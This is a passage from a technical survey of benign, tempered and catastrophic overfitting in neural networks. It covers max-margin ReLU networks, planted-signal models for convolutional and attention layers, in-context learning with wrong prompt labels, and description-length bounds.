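In September 2026, Drabik and colleagues derived the exact form of the global solution for any one-dimensional data set with at least three label changes. Between neighbours with opposite labels, f is a straight line from one label's value to the other's, and it bends only within groups of equal labels. The maximum-margin network therefore makes the same predictions as the one-nearest-neighbour rule, as straight-line interpolation does, and its expected clean error is p.

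If the norm includes the biases, as it does for Kornowski and colleagues, the proof also needs data on both sides of zero, so it covers inputs spread between −1 and 1 but not between 0 and 1.

For stationary points that may not be local minima, the bounds are much wider. Up to constant factors, the expected clean error is at least p⁵ and at most √p. Both bounds use results about one-dimensional ReLU networks that Itay Safran, Gal Vardi and Jason Lee published in 2022. The lower bound holds because the slope of f can increase at no more than two points within a run of − examples. If f rose to zero or above in each of the four gaps between five consecutive − examples, its slope would increase at least three times, so f stays negative throughout at least one of those gaps. Five given labels are all wrong with probability p⁵, and each gap is about 1/n long, so these gaps cover a share of the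 inputs proportional to p⁵ however large n is.

The upper bound √p comes from classical learning theory. A training set has about 2p(1 − p)n places where the label changes between neighbours, and f has at most 32 times that many straight pieces, plus 67. This limits the network's capacity, so the usual guarantee bounds the error by a constant times √p. The large constants make the limit on pieces loose. With 1,000 examples and p = 0.1, there are about 180 label changes, so the limit is about 5,800 pieces, far more than the number of examples. Drabik and colleagues show that the global solution needs only as many pieces as there are label changes.

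At p = 0.1, p⁵ is 0.00001 and √p is 0.32, so the theorem for stationary points rules out benign overfitting but bounds the error only loosely. Experiments can partly show whether training reaches better points. Drabik and colleagues trained networks with a small weight penalty on random one-dimensional data, 60 times per setting. The best runs reached the global minimum of the penalised loss, but the average run usually ended well above it. When they added a linear term, called a skip connection, to the network's output, training consistently came close to the minimum. They also proved that with this term every stationary point of the margin problem is a global minimum. But the 2020 convergence theorem does not cover networks with a skip connection, because doubling the weights no longer scales the whole output by the same factor.

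These results are for classification. In regression, one-dimensional ReLU networks can also overfit catastrophically, depending on how one measures the error.

### Many dimensions: memorising only the wrong labels

On a sphere in many dimensions, two random inputs of length 1 are nearly perpendicular, with an inner product of about 1/√d. At a stationary point, every weight vector is a combination of training inputs, so a new input is nearly perpendicular to the weight vectors too. The output at almost every new input is then close to

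base output = Σ vⱼ max(0, bⱼ).

If the base output is clearly positive, the network predicts + almost everywhere and the clean error is close to zero. Maximising the margin favours a positive base output if most training labels are +.

Suppose the training inputs are exactly perpendicular. Let s be the sum of the inputs with wrong labels and r the sum of those with correct labels. Then s·x is 1 at every wrongly labelled example and 0 at every other one, and r·x is the reverse. Both of these small networks fit all the labels:

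with a base output of 1: f(x) = 1 − 2 max(0, s·x)

with a base output of 0: f(x) = max(0, r·x) − max(0, s·x).

The network with a base output of 1 memorises only the wrong labels, and its output at a typical new input is about 1. The other network has to memorise every label. Its output is zero or negative wherever r·x ≤ 0, so it is wrong on at least half of the sphere.

The sum of m perpendicular vectors of length 1 has length √m, so the cost of memorising m labels in one unit grows like √m. With 500 examples, the smallest squared norms of the two networks are:

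| p | Wrong labels | Base output 1 | Base output 0 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 25 | 22 | 54 |
| 0.2 | 100 | 42 | 60 |
| 0.4 | 200 | 59 | 63 |
| 0.5 | 250 | 65 | 63 |

When wrong labels are rare, raising the bias is much cheaper. The advantage shrinks as p grows and is gone at p = 0.5.

Kornowski and colleagues proved a version of this for inputs that are only nearly perpendicular. Any network that fits the data with a base output of at most 1/2 has a squared norm of at least a constant times the square root of the number of correct labels. They also constructed a network whose squared norm is at most 9 times the square root of the number of wrong labels. If p is below some constant, a network close to the maximum margin must therefore have a base output above 1/2.

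Their theorem states that, with probability at least 1 − δ, the clean error is at most ε if

d ≥ C n² log(n/ε) log(n/δ),

p is below a constant, and n is large enough for the number of wrong labels to be near pn. The network must be a stationary point whose squared norm is at most c/√p times the smallest possible one. Its width is irrelevant. Because ε appears only inside a logarithm, the error falls exponentially as d grows at a fixed n. The theorem extends to other distributions with nearly perpendicular inputs, such as normally distributed ones, but the proof depends on the true label being constant.

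The factor n² comes from a worst-case estimate. The proof sums the overlaps between one input and the mislabelled ones as if every overlap had the same sign, which gives about pn/√d. Since the signs are random, the sum is usually closer to √(pn/d), which is small when d is well above pn. A sharper proof may be possible.

Training may not come close to the maximum margin, so Kornowski and colleagues also proved a theorem that covers every stationary point. The theorem is for networks whose output weights are fixed at +1 for half of the units and −1 for the other half. Its conditions are much stricter, with d at least of order n⁴k⁴, up to logarithms, and p at most a constant divided by k², where k is the width.

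The noise condition follows from the formula for a stationary point. Each bias is a sum of the multipliers λᵢ, in which correct and wrong labels have opposite signs, so correct labels raise the base output and wrong ones lower it. If the base output were at most 1/4, each correct label would have a multiplier of at least 1/(4k) and each wrong label one of at most 5/2. Adding these up over all units gives

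base output ≥ (correct labels)/(4k) − (5k/2) × (wrong labels).

If there is less than about one wrong label per 10k² correct ones, the right side is large, which contradicts the assumption. With ten units, this condition allows at most about one wrong label per thousand correct ones. Kornowski and colleagues consider the dependence on width a limitation of the proof.

### Networks without bias terms

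Without biases, the base output is zero, so the network can't output + by default on inputs unlike the training data. Kornowski and colleagues showed that a network with two units and no biases overfits catastrophically. If at least one training label is −, one unit must have a negative output weight. The other unit is off on half of the sphere, and there the output is zero or negative. The clean error is therefore at least 1/2 for every such network that fits the data, however it was trained and however large n and d are.

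For k units without biases, the clean error is at least 2^(−k). Each unit outputs zero on half of the sphere. If the weight vectors are perpendicular, all the units with positive output weights are zero together on at least a 2^(−k) fraction of the sphere, and the network cannot predict + there.

This argument does not cover every choice of weights, because two units with opposite weight vectors are never both off. For perpendicular training inputs, the three-unit network |r·x| − max(0, s·x) fits all the labels, and its clean error is arctan(√(p/(1 − p)))/π. At p = 0.05 this is 7%, which is below 2^(−3) = 12.5%. This error does not shrink with more data or more dimensions, so the overfitting is still not benign.

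In principle, a very wide network doesn't need biases, because units whose weight vectors point in all directions can have a nearly constant sum over the sphere. But training could still end at a bad solution. For perpendicular training inputs, Kornowski and colleagues constructed a stationary point in which one unit responds to the sum of all the correctly labelled inputs and a separate unit memorises each wrong label. With m wrong labels, its clean error is at least 1/2 − 2^(−m), which is above 0.499 for m = 10. So no theorem can guarantee benign overfitting at every stationary point of a network without biases.

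### Experiments between the two extremes

The theorems don't cover dimensions from 2 up to about n². To study this range, Kornowski and colleagues trained two-layer networks with 1,000 units on 500 or 2,000 points from spheres of various dimensions. They used stochastic gradient descent on the logistic loss for 20,000 epochs, with p from 0.05 to 0.5, and averaged ten runs per setting. Every network fitted all its training labels. Runs of 100,000 epochs gave the same results.

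At low d, the clean error was close to a straight line in p, as in the ten-dimensional experiment by Mallinar and colleagues. As d increased relative to n, the curves moved towards zero with no sharp threshold. At small p, the error was already close to zero in dimensions far below those the theorem requires, which are on the order of n². For 500 examples, n² is 250,000, before constants and logarithms.

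The simple network 1 − 2 max(0, s·x) suggests why. With 500 examples, 25 wrong labels and d = 2,000, the typical size of s·x at a new input is √(25/2,000) = 0.11. The network predicts − only if s·x exceeds 0.5, about 4.5 times the typical size. This shows that a fit with nearly zero test error exists at d = 4n, though not that gradient descent finds it.

When p was close to 0.5, the clean error stayed well above zero even at the highest dimensions tested. At p = 0.5, the labels are coin flips and no method can beat chance. But at p = 0.45, the majority of 500 labels is + in almost 99% of training sets, so a majority vote would nearly always be right. The theorem doesn't apply to such high noise, and in the table above, raising the bias helps little at p = 0.4.

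Networks of width 50 and 3,000 gave nearly the same curves at d = 250, 2,000 and 10,000, which supports the view that the condition on p and k² is an artefact of the proof. Three-layer networks with 1,000 units per layer also behaved much like two-layer ones. But all the networks were fully connected and the true label was always positive, so the experiments do not show whether width and depth matter for other architectures or tasks.

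### The unproved middle range

Kornowski and colleagues list two settings as open problems, any fixed dimension d above 1 and any d that grows more slowly than n². No later theorem seems to settle what gradient descent does on this task in either setting, but several cover neighbouring cases. In February 2026, *Harmful Overfitting in Sobolev Spaces* still said that almost all results on benign overfitting in networks require d to be well above n.

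The closest result, from *Benign overfitting in leaky ReLU networks with moderate input dimension* (Karhadkar, George and colleagues, 2024), lowers the required input dimension from about n² to a constant times n. It covers two-layer networks whose units scale down negative inputs instead of setting them to zero. The proof, like that of Kornowski and colleagues, uses the fact that the trained weights are not much larger than the smallest ones that fit the labels. However, the result applies to data in which one direction of the input reveals the true label. The networks have no biases, which matter less in this task because the true label is not + everywhere.

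Park and colleagues proved benign overfitting in fixed dimensions from 2 upwards, but their result requires squared loss and specially localised initial weights, so it does not explain the classifiers in these experiments. *Provable Tempered Overfitting of Minimal Nets and Typical Nets* (2024) covers deep networks with binary weights without requiring a very high or very low dimension, but it does not analyse gradient descent. *Deep lifts* (October 2026) derived an error bound for interpolating networks in regression that is roughly proportional to the share of corrupted labels. The bound holds at a fixed n, so it does not determine the limit either.

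## Networks that learn a planted signal while memorising noise

In the task that Kornowski and colleagues studied, the true label was always +, so a network had nothing to learn from the input. Most theorems on benign overfitting in networks use data with a class signal instead. In the simplest version, an input is

x = cμ + z,

where c is the true class, +1 or −1, μ is a fixed vector called the signal, and z is a list of d independent random numbers with mean zero and variance 1. The recorded label y equals c, except that it flips with probability p.

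Each example has its own random part z, drawn from the same distribution. The length of z is about √d, usually far more than the length of μ. The random parts of two examples are again nearly perpendicular, because their inner product is about √d in size, while the inner product of z with itself is about d. A network can therefore use an example's own z to memorise a wrong label.

### Adding up the training examples

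Even a simple classifier can learn a planted signal while memorising noise. It adds up the training inputs, each multiplied by its recorded label, to get w = Σ yᵢxᵢ, and classifies a new input x by the sign of w·x. For a linear model with the logistic loss, one step of gradient descent from zero weights gives a multiple of this w.

If k of the n labels are wrong, the signal parts add up to (n − 2k)μ, and the random parts add up to Σ yᵢzᵢ. The scores are then about

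new input, for its true class: (n − 2k)|μ|²

training example with a correct label: d + (n − 2k)|μ|²

training example with a wrong label, for that wrong label: d − (n − 2k)|μ|²

plus a random term of size about √(nd) in each case. The d in the training scores comes from the example's own random part. It outweighs the signal at a wrongly labelled example if d is well above n|μ|². At a new input the signal only has to exceed √(nd), which means that n|μ|⁴ must be well above d. When few labels are wrong, the classifier fits every label and still predicts well if

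n|μ|² ≪ d ≪ n|μ|⁴.

The table gives one case on each side of the threshold n|μ|⁴ = d, both with 100 examples, ten of them with wrong labels, and d = 100,000.

| | Signal length 10 | Signal length 3 |
|---|---|---|
| n × (signal length)⁴ / d | 10 | 0.08 |
| Signal term at a new input | 8,000 | 720 |
| Typical size of the random term | 3,300 | 3,200 |
| Score of a wrong training label | 92,000 | 99,000 |
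| Clean error | 0.7% | 41% |
| Error against noisy labels | 11% | 43% |

Both classifiers fit all 100 labels, but only the one with the longer signal predicts well.

### From the sum to a trained network

A trained network does not weight all examples equally. With the logistic loss, example i pushes the weights with a strength of

gᵢ = 1/(1 + e^(yᵢ f(xᵢ))),

which is close to 1 while the network gets the recorded label badly wrong and close to 0 once it fits the label well. Wrong labels conflict with the signal, so their gᵢ could stay large until they dominate training.

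Frei, Chatterji and Bartlett (2022), in *Benign Overfitting without Linearity*, proved that this does not happen in two-layer networks with a smoothed leaky ReLU activation, which shrinks negative inputs instead of setting them to zero. The ratio between any two of the gᵢ stays below a constant throughout training. The score of an example with a large gᵢ rises quickly, because the example's inner product with itself is about d and the other examples barely affect it, and its gᵢ then falls back towards the rest. The network therefore behaves much like the plain sum, with the correct labels in the majority.

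Their theorem holds for any width and for arbitrarily long training. For a large enough constant C, it requires

- d ≥ C n² log n and d ≥ C n|μ|²
- |μ|² ≥ C log n
- p ≤ 1/C.

(The logarithms also contain the allowed probability of failure.) Gradient descent with small steps and small initial weights then fits every training label, and

test error ≤ p + 2e^(−n|μ|⁴/(Cd)).

Up to constants in the exponent, no method can do better when labels flip at random. Since d is at least of order n|μ|², the exponent is at most of order |μ|², so the error can go to zero only if the signal gets longer as n and d grow. Because d ≥ n², n|μ|⁴ can exceed d only if |μ| is above d^(1/8). This requirement is weak. For d = 100,000, the threshold is about 4, while the random part has a length of 316.

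The weights move far from their initial values in the first step, so the result does not rely on the neural tangent kernel. However, it gives no lower bound on the error, so it does not show where benign overfitting ends.

### Splitting each neuron's weights

Two papers on convolutional networks found such a boundary by tracking the signal and the memorised noise separately. In both, the input has two patches, the signal cμ and the random part z, like the object and the background in a photograph. Each neuron, or filter, applies the same weights to both patches and adds the results.

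Gradient descent only ever adds multiples of training patches to a filter. Cao, Chen and colleagues (2022), in *Benign Overfitting in Two-layer Convolutional Neural Networks*, therefore wrote each filter as

w = initial weights ± γ μ/|μ|² + Σ ρᵢ zᵢ/|zᵢ|²,

with a sign that depends on which class the filter votes for. The number γ is about the filter's response to the signal, and ρᵢ is about its response to the random patch of training example i.

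In *Benign Overfitting in Two-layer ReLU Convolutional Neural Networks*, Kou, Chen and colleagues (2023) tracked these numbers for ordinary ReLU filters and flipped labels. At each step, every correctly labelled example whose signal patch activates a filter raises that filter's γ by an amount proportional to gᵢ|μ|², and every wrongly labelled one lowers it. Example i raises its own ρᵢ by an amount proportional to gᵢd in the filters that count towards its recorded label and are activated by its random patch. Since the gᵢ stay balanced here too, γ keeps growing if few labels are wrong, and its ratio to the sum of the ρᵢ stays at about |μ|²/d throughout training.

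With signal length 10, γ is about 0.08 if every ρᵢ has reached 1. A wrongly labelled training example then gets −0.08 from the signal and 1 from the network's stored copy of its noise, so the network reproduces the wrong label. A new random patch overlaps with each stored pattern by about 1/√d = 0.003, and with all 100 together by about 0.03, so the signal's 0.08 usually decides the prediction on a new example. With signal length 3, γ is 0.007 and the overlap is still 0.03, so the overlap usually outweighs the signal.

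If n|μ|² is below d, as in both cases, each memory grows faster than the signal part, and the network fits wrong labels almost from the start. If n|μ|² is above d, the network learns the signal first, misclassifies the wrongly labelled examples for a while, and memorises them later.

The theorem of Kou and colleagues needs similar conditions to the one for clusters, plus a width of at least order log n. Once the training loss is small enough, and for constants C₁, C₂ and C₃,

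if n|μ|⁴ ≥ C₁d, test error ≤ p + e^(−n|μ|⁴/(C₂d))

if n|μ|⁴ ≤ C₃d, test error ≥ p + 0.1.

At p = 0.1, an excess risk of 0.1 corresponds to a clean error of 12.5%. The theorem does not establish whether the error below the threshold levels off or keeps increasing, so its "harmful" overfitting can be tempered or catastrophic.

Kou and colleagues also trained networks with ten filters per class on 20 examples, with p = 0.1, d from 100 to 1,100 and signal lengths from 1 to 11. With signal length 5 and d = 100, the training loss went to zero and the test error reached 0.1, the Bayes risk. In this case n|μ|⁴/d is 125, and d violates the theorem's conditions because it is smaller than both n² (400) and n|μ|² (500).

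### When one part wins the race

The filters of Cao and colleagues raise their response to a power q above 2 instead of using it directly. A filter's learning speed then grows with its current response, so a small lead compounds. The signal response starts at a value proportional to |μ| and receives pushes from all n examples. A memory starts higher, in proportion to √d, but only its own example adds to it. Working out the two growth times gives

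signal: proportional to 1/|μ|^q,  memory: proportional to n/d^(q/2),

with the same factor in front. The signal wins if n(|μ|/√d)^q is above 1, up to logarithmic factors. The filters then learn it and memorise almost nothing. Otherwise they memorise the random patches, barely learn the signal, and have a test loss that stays above a constant.

Cao and colleagues flipped no labels, so a network on the benign side of this boundary can fit the data exactly without memorising anything. Their condition on the dimension d is also strict, since for q = 3 it must be at least of order m⁴n⁴, where m is the number of filters per class.

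The power matters a good deal. For n = 100 and d = 100,000, and with all constants and logarithms ignored, the thresholds are:

| Activation | Condition for learning the signal | Signal length needed |
|---|---|---|
| ReLU | n × (signal length)⁴ above d | 5.6 |
| Squared ReLU | n × (signal length)² above d | 32 |
| Cubed ReLU | n × (signal length)³ above d^1.5 | 68 |

The row for the squared ReLU comes from *How Does Label Noise Gradient Descent Improve Generalization* (Huang, Han and colleagues, 2025), which covers training below the threshold, again with correct labels. Ordinary gradient descent reaches an arbitrarily small training loss there, but its test error is at least 0.24. If training instead flips a new, small random share of the labels at every step, memorisation of the noise stays bounded while the signal continues to grow, and the test error is at most 2e^(−Cd/n²). The training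 loss then stays above a constant, so the method avoids harmful overfitting by not fitting the data closely. Huang and colleagues also trained the VGG-16 image classifier on CIFAR-10 photographs with noise added to their fine detail, and random flipping helped more when that noise was stronger.

### Attention has to choose

Attention is the part of a transformer that decides how much weight to give each piece, or token, of its input. Magen, Shang and colleagues (2024), in *Benign Overfitting in Single-Head Attention*, studied a model with a single attention unit. An input has T tokens, one of which is the signal, μ₁ for one class and a perpendicular μ₂ of the same length for the other. The remaining tokens are random. The model computes

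f(X) = Σ sₜ (v·xₜ),  with sₜ proportional to e^(a·xₜ),

where the weights sₜ add up to 1, and training adjusts both v and a.

Starting from zero, the model gives all tokens equal weight. After one large step of gradient descent, it fits the correctly labelled examples but not the wrongly labelled ones. The wrongly labelled examples now have larger losses, so the next step strengthens v's memory of them most. It also shifts attention towards random tokens in those examples and towards the signal token in the others. After two steps the model fits every label. The theorem requires a signal length of at least order √(d/n), d of at least order n² log n/p², and a small p.

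Magen and colleagues showed this in a simulation with n = 200, d = 40,000, two tokens, a signal length of 30 and 5% wrong labels. With a smaller step size, the model needed about 150 steps instead of two.

For the maximum-margin solution, they proved that the requirement on the signal is necessary as well as sufficient, up to a constant. Below it, with two tokens, the clean error is at least 1/16. A rough count of weight lengths shows why. To give every example a score of 1, v can use the signal, which costs a squared length of 2/|μ|² in total, or a random token of each example, which costs 1/d per example. Using the signal for the n − k correct labels is cheaper if

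|μ|²/d > 2/(n − k).

With 10% wrong labels, this is about 2.2/n. In simulations of gradient descent with d = 900 and five tokens, the boundary between good and bad test accuracy was close to |μ|²/d = 2.1/n.

The convolutional network adds up its responses to the signal and the random patch, so even a weak signal contributes to every score. Attention weights have a fixed total, so putting more weight on the signal leaves less for the random token. With 100 examples, ten wrong labels and d = 100,000, the count above gives a minimum signal length of about 47, so the signal of length 10 that was enough for the simple sum would be too weak.

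In *Benign Overfitting in Adversarial Training for Vision Transformers*, Zhang, Ding and colleagues (April 2026) prove a theorem about a model closer to a real vision transformer, which cuts an image into patches and treats them as tokens. They train the query, key and value weights on inputs that an adversary may shift by up to a distance τ per token. If n|μ|²/d is at least a constant and τ is smaller than |μ| by at least a logarithmic factor, the attention weights train almost as they would without an adversary. For larger τ, up to a constant fraction of |μ|, the attention stays nearly uniform and the model acts like a linear one, which needs a stronger signal. In both cases the clean error is at most e^(−C|μ|²), and the error under attack is at most e^(−C(|μ| − τ)²). The theorem assumes that d is at least of order n² and that the labels are correct, so the model fits the training data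 exactly without memorising wrong labels.

### Wrong labels in the prompt

A transformer can also overfit without any change to its weights. In in-context learning, a model receives labelled examples in its prompt and then answers a new query. Frei and Vardi (2024), in *Trained Transformer Classifiers Generalize and Exhibit Benign Overfitting In-Context*, analysed a simplified linear transformer that predicts the label of x from the sign of

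((1/n) Σ yᵢxᵢ)·Wx,

where the n examples are those in the prompt and W is a matrix learned beforehand on many other tasks, each with its own random signal. If W is close to a multiple of the identity, this is exactly the sum of training examples from the start of the section.

They proved that the model can answer queries with an error near the noise rate when some prompt labels are wrong, even though it was trained only on correct labels. With enough training tasks, the signal in the prompt can be much weaker than in training. One term of their error bound shrinks exponentially with √n|μ|²/√d, the square root of the ratio n|μ|⁴/d. The model also reproduces the wrong labels in its prompt if d is large and the signal is not too strong.

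Chandrupatla, Bangayan and Leng (2026) tested this model with prompts of 20 examples in *Investigation into In-Context Learning Capabilities of Transformers*. They report that with d = 500, a signal length of 6.7 and 40% of the prompt labels flipped, the model memorised the prompt labels and still answered clean queries well. However, they write that its accuracy on training tasks never reached 100%.

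This result should be read with caution. With 20 labels and a flip probability of 0.4, most labels are wrong in about 13% of prompts and exactly half are wrong in another 12%, so no method can answer more than about 81% of clean queries correctly. If accuracy on the evaluation tasks was higher, their prompts must have contained fewer wrong labels than the training prompts.

The results at 20% flips raise the same doubt. Chandrupatla and colleagues report 100% accuracy on both the prompt labels and the queries. But the model's score in favour of a typical wrong label is about 500 − 12 × 45 = −40, so it should fail to reproduce most wrong labels.

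Another of their experiments fits the theory better. With d = 1,500, a signal length of 9 and 20% flips in both prompts and queries, the model reproduced 99% of the prompt labels and predicted 80% of the query labels, the most possible with 20% flipped. A wrong label's score is about 1,500 − 12 × 80 = 540, well above the random term of about 170. When they reduced the signal length to 1.35, query accuracy fell to about 50%, which is chance.

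They also gave such tasks to commercial language models as text. Those tests hid each prompt label before asking for it, so they could not show whether a model had memorised the label.

### How much room the memories need

These theorems assume nearly perpendicular inputs and a dimension far above the number of examples, and CIFAR-10 satisfies neither assumption. It has about 16 times as many training images as coordinates per image, so the images cannot all be perpendicular to one another, and neighbouring images are often similar.

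The proof of the cluster theorem relies heavily on this assumption, as the paper acknowledges. The factor n² comes from a worst-case sum of the overlaps between examples, as in the theorem of Kornowski and colleagues, so both theorems probably require a higher dimension than the mechanism needs. The simulation of Kou and colleagues with d = 100 and n = 20 also suggests this.

In their work on leaky ReLU networks, Karhadkar and colleagues avoided that sum. Once d is a large enough multiple of n, the n × d table of random parts has no direction that is much weaker than the others, so memorising k labels takes a squared weight length of about k, whichever labels they are. (They scale the inputs to a length of about 1.) If the signal makes up a share γ of an input's squared length, learning it costs about 1/γ. Their theorem for benign overfitting requires γ to be at least of order 1/k, where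 k is the number of wrong labels, and k to be at most a small fraction of n. Networks trained by gradient descent on the hinge loss, which is zero once every score exceeds 1, then fit all labels after finitely many steps, and

clean error ≤ e^(−Cd/k).

The lower dimension requires a stronger signal. For d = 100,000 and k = 10, a share of 1/k corresponds to a signal length of about 100 in the earlier units, compared with 5.6 for the ReLU threshold. Karhadkar and colleagues also proved a lower bound of the same form with a different constant, so the error does not vanish if d grows in proportion to n and a fixed share of labels is wrong, because d/k then stays constant. Overfitting is tempered in that case, though the error may be very small. It is benign if d grows faster than k. When γ is below order 1/d, which corresponds to a signal length below a constant, the error is at least 1/8.

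All of these results still require d to be larger than n. Karhadkar and colleagues assume that a linear rule can fit the training data exactly, including the wrong labels, which is generally impossible when n is much larger than d. Frei, Chatterji and Bartlett asked in 2022 whether a network with more weights than examples can overfit benignly when n exceeds d. Park and colleagues showed that it can in regression, with localised initial weights. Mallinar and colleagues' results on image classifiers suggest that it cannot with ordinary training.

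The signal in these models is also very simple, because a single direction, or two for attention, determines the true class. Karhadkar and colleagues cite a proof of benign overfitting for a task that no linear rule can solve, in which the class depends on whether two signals agree. That proof requires d to be of order n⁵, and n⁵ is ten billion for 100 examples.

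## Tempered error without gradient descent: short descriptions and typical networks

The theorems about planted signals and constant labels depend on the weights that gradient descent reaches. Researchers have also studied learners that don't use gradient descent, and instead return either the shortest description that fits the data or a network drawn at random from all those that fit it. Their test error can be derived by counting bits. When each label flips with probability p, the clean error tends to p, as with the nearest-neighbour rule. Mallinar and colleagues measured nearly the same error in image classifiers.

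### What it costs to store wrong labels

Suppose a short rule gives the true labels, and 100 of 1,000 recorded labels are wrong. A list of which ones are wrong takes about 464 bits, the base-2 logarithm of the number of ways to choose 100 items from 1,000. For large n, the cost per example is

H(p) = −p log₂ p − (1 − p) log₂(1 − p),

the binary entropy, which is 0.469 bits at p = 0.1. Nikolaou's figure of 0.595 bits per example is the average of H(0.2) and H(0.1). All interpolating models store this noise, so their test error depends on what else they store.

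A predictor cannot use a list of positions, because it receives an input without its place in the training set. It could instead store the wrongly labelled inputs and reverse the rule's answer on them, like the spiky model of the ten-example data set. If the inputs are random bit strings, roughly the first 20 bits are needed to tell 1,000 of them apart, so storing 100 inputs takes about 2,000 bits.

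Manoj and Srebro (2023), in *Interpolation Learning With Minimum Description Length*, found a shorter way. Take a function that decides at random, separately for every possible input, whether to reverse the rule's answer, and reverses it with probability p. It matches the actual flips on all n training examples with probability

p^(pn) (1 − p)^((1 − p)n) = 2^(−nH(p)).

In a list of somewhat more than 2^(nH(p)) such functions, at least one very probably matches all the training labels. Specifying its position in the list takes about nH(p) bits, or 469 bits for the 1,000 examples. But this function also reverses the rule on a fraction p of new inputs, so its clean error is p.

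### Why a short exact fit cannot be far wrong

A fixed program with test error R agrees with all n noisy labels with probability (1 − R)ⁿ. At most 2^b programs have a length of b bits or less, if no program is the beginning of another. When 2^b (1 − R)ⁿ is tiny, probably none of the short programs with error R fits the data. An exact fit of b bits therefore has a test error of at most about 1 − 2^(−b/n). With b close to nH(p), the limit is

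1 − 2^(−H(p)) = 1 − p^p (1 − p)^(1 − p),

or 0.278 at p = 0.1.

Manoj and Srebro proved this bound for the minimum description length rule, which returns the shortest program, in a general-purpose programming language, that fits every training label. The bound covers any kind of label noise, including errors that depend on the input. For random flips, they proved that the test error tends to 2p(1 − p), the same limit as for the nearest-neighbour rule. At p = 0.1, this is 0.18.

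The sharper result comes from asking what a program reveals about its training inputs. An interpolating program disagrees with the true rule on a share p of the training inputs. If it disagrees on a different share q of new inputs, then its answers help to tell training inputs from new ones. This information costs at least

p log₂(p/q) + (1 − p) log₂((1 − p)/(1 − q))

bits per example on top of H(p). At p = 0.1, a clean error of 5% costs at least 30 extra bits per 1,000 examples, and a clean error of 1% costs at least 208. The shortest program has almost no bits to spare, so q tends to p.

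As q goes to zero, this number of bits grows without limit. With random flips, a program can therefore overfit benignly only if its length grows faster than n. The list of stored inputs grows this fast because it uses about 2 log₂ n bits for each wrong label.

The limits require that some program can compute the true rule and that no input occurs with two different labels. They also require that the number of leading bits needed to tell the training inputs apart grows more slowly than exponentially in n. Otherwise the input dimension does not matter. Manoj and Srebro do not know whether any task raises the learned rule's error above 2p(1 − p), so 0.278 may be too pessimistic for noise that is not random.

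### Short in which language?

The argument relies on a language that can combine a good rule with a random correction with little added length. *Quantifying Overfitting along the Regularization Path for Two-Part-Code MDL in Supervised Classification* (Zhu and Srebro, 2025) shows how badly the shortest fit can do without such a language. In its example, each input is an endless string of bits, and each rule in the language predicts that the label equals one particular bit. Rules that use earlier bits have shorter descriptions. The first bit matches the label 90% of the time, and each of the others matches it independently with probability 1 − R.

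The first bit is wrong on some training examples, so the learner must choose another bit that is right on all n by chance. Such a bit exists, typically around position (1 − R)^(−n), but its error on new inputs is R. Since R can be arbitrarily close to 1, the overfitting can be catastrophic even though a rule with 10% error has a very short description.

Zhu and Srebro also study a learner that can make training errors and minimises λ times the description length plus the number of bits needed to list the errors. If a rule with 10% error is available, the worst-case limit of the test error over all languages and tasks is 0.478 for λ = 0.5 and 0.278 for λ = 1. This limit falls to 0.1 if λ grows with n, but more slowly than n/log n. A general-purpose programming language with no penalty thus has the same guarantee as the worst language at λ = 1. The label flips in these worst cases are not purely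 random. With purely random flips, the learner with λ = 1 eventually reaches the Bayes risk on any fixed task, though possibly very slowly.

### The smallest network and a random one

Manoj and Srebro's short program finds its list of functions by searching through all possible lists. This takes doubly exponential time, so their proof does not apply to the smallest neural network that fits the data. *Provable Tempered Overfitting of Minimal Nets and Typical Nets* (Harel, Hoza and colleagues, 2024) replaces the search with an explicit construction from the theory of pseudorandom numbers. Its 14-layer network reproduces any pattern of flips with about nH(p) weights, each of which is 0 or 1 and so stores one bit. Two more layers combine this network with a small "teacher" network that computes the true labels.

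The theorem is about fully connected networks with at least 16 layers, whose inputs are strings of d bits. Each unit adds up its inputs, multiplies the sum by −1, 0 or 1, adds a whole-number bias, and outputs 1 if the result is positive and 0 otherwise. Among networks of a given depth that fit the data, the learner picks one with the fewest weights. Its test error has the same limits as that of the shortest program:

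| Learner | Label noise | Limit of the test error | At p = 0.1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| One nearest neighbour | Random flips | 2p(1 − p) | 0.18 |
| Shortest program | Random flips | 2p(1 − p) | 0.18 |
| Smallest binary network | Random flips | 2p(1 − p) | 0.18 |
| Random binary network | Random flips | 2p(1 − p) | 0.18 |
| Shortest program or either binary network | Any | At most 1 − 2^(−H(p)) | 0.278 |

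The number of examples must be well above d² log d and large compared with the size of the teacher. For evenly spread inputs it must also be well below 2^(d/2), so that the same input is unlikely to occur twice. If we ignore constants, a million examples require d to be between about 40 and 340. The dimension must grow with n because there are only 2^d possible inputs, but it can grow as slowly as a little over 2 log₂ n.

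The random network in the table comes from drawing every weight, bias and multiplier at random until a network fits all the labels. *How Uniform Random Weights Induce Non-uniform Bias* (2024) had shown that such networks generalise when the labels are correct and a narrow teacher network exists. When some labels are wrong, the proof needs layers wider than n^(3/4), where n is the number of training examples. For a million examples, that is about 32,000 units per layer, or about a billion weights between two such layers.

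Such a large network can still have a small error because most of its weights don't need particular values. A multiplier of 0 and a suitable bias switch a surplus unit off, whatever its incoming weights are. The chance that a random network fits the data therefore depends on the number of units, not the number of weights. The argument uses the negative logarithm of that chance in place of the description length.

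The guarantee is useful only for very large data sets, because its error term is roughly the square root of (number of units × log of the width)/n. For a network with 16 layers of 32,000 units, this term is well above 1 at a million examples, even with the hidden constant set to 1.

Allowing each weight to take more values weakens the guarantee for arbitrary noise too. With Q possible values per weight, the bound becomes 1 − Q^(−H(p)). At p = 0.1 it is 0.478 for four values and exceeds 0.5, the error of random guessing, for five or more. The bound gets worse because the number of possible networks grows while the construction still stores only one bit per weight. Harel and colleagues expect that a tighter result would need smaller interpolating networks that use the extra values.

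### Random networks with real-valued weights

In *Deep lifts* (October 2026), Madhow and Wang extended the random draw to ReLU networks of any depth with real-valued weights. They draw all weights uniformly from a bounded interval, on the condition that the network fits every label to within a small tolerance. They measure the error as the probability that the output at a new input differs from the truth by more than this tolerance.

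Suppose a network of width w and depth d′ computes the true function, and the random network has width W and depth D. A "deep lift" embeds the small network in the large one. In each layer, the weights and biases among w units stay close to those of the small network. The other units have tiny incoming weights from those w units and strongly negative biases, so they always output zero and their outgoing weights can take any value. With w = 5 and W = 100, a typical layer has 10,100 weights and biases, of which 600 are constrained and 9,500 are free.

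Good networks therefore fill a share of the weight space that shrinks exponentially in wWD, not in the total number of weights, which is about W²D. A network with error t fits n correct labels with probability at most e^(−tn). Once tn is well above wd′WD, up to logarithms, where d′ accounts for the depth of the small network, the lifts far outnumber the networks with error t that fit the data. So a typical random network that fits the data has error at most of order wd′WD/n, up to logarithms.

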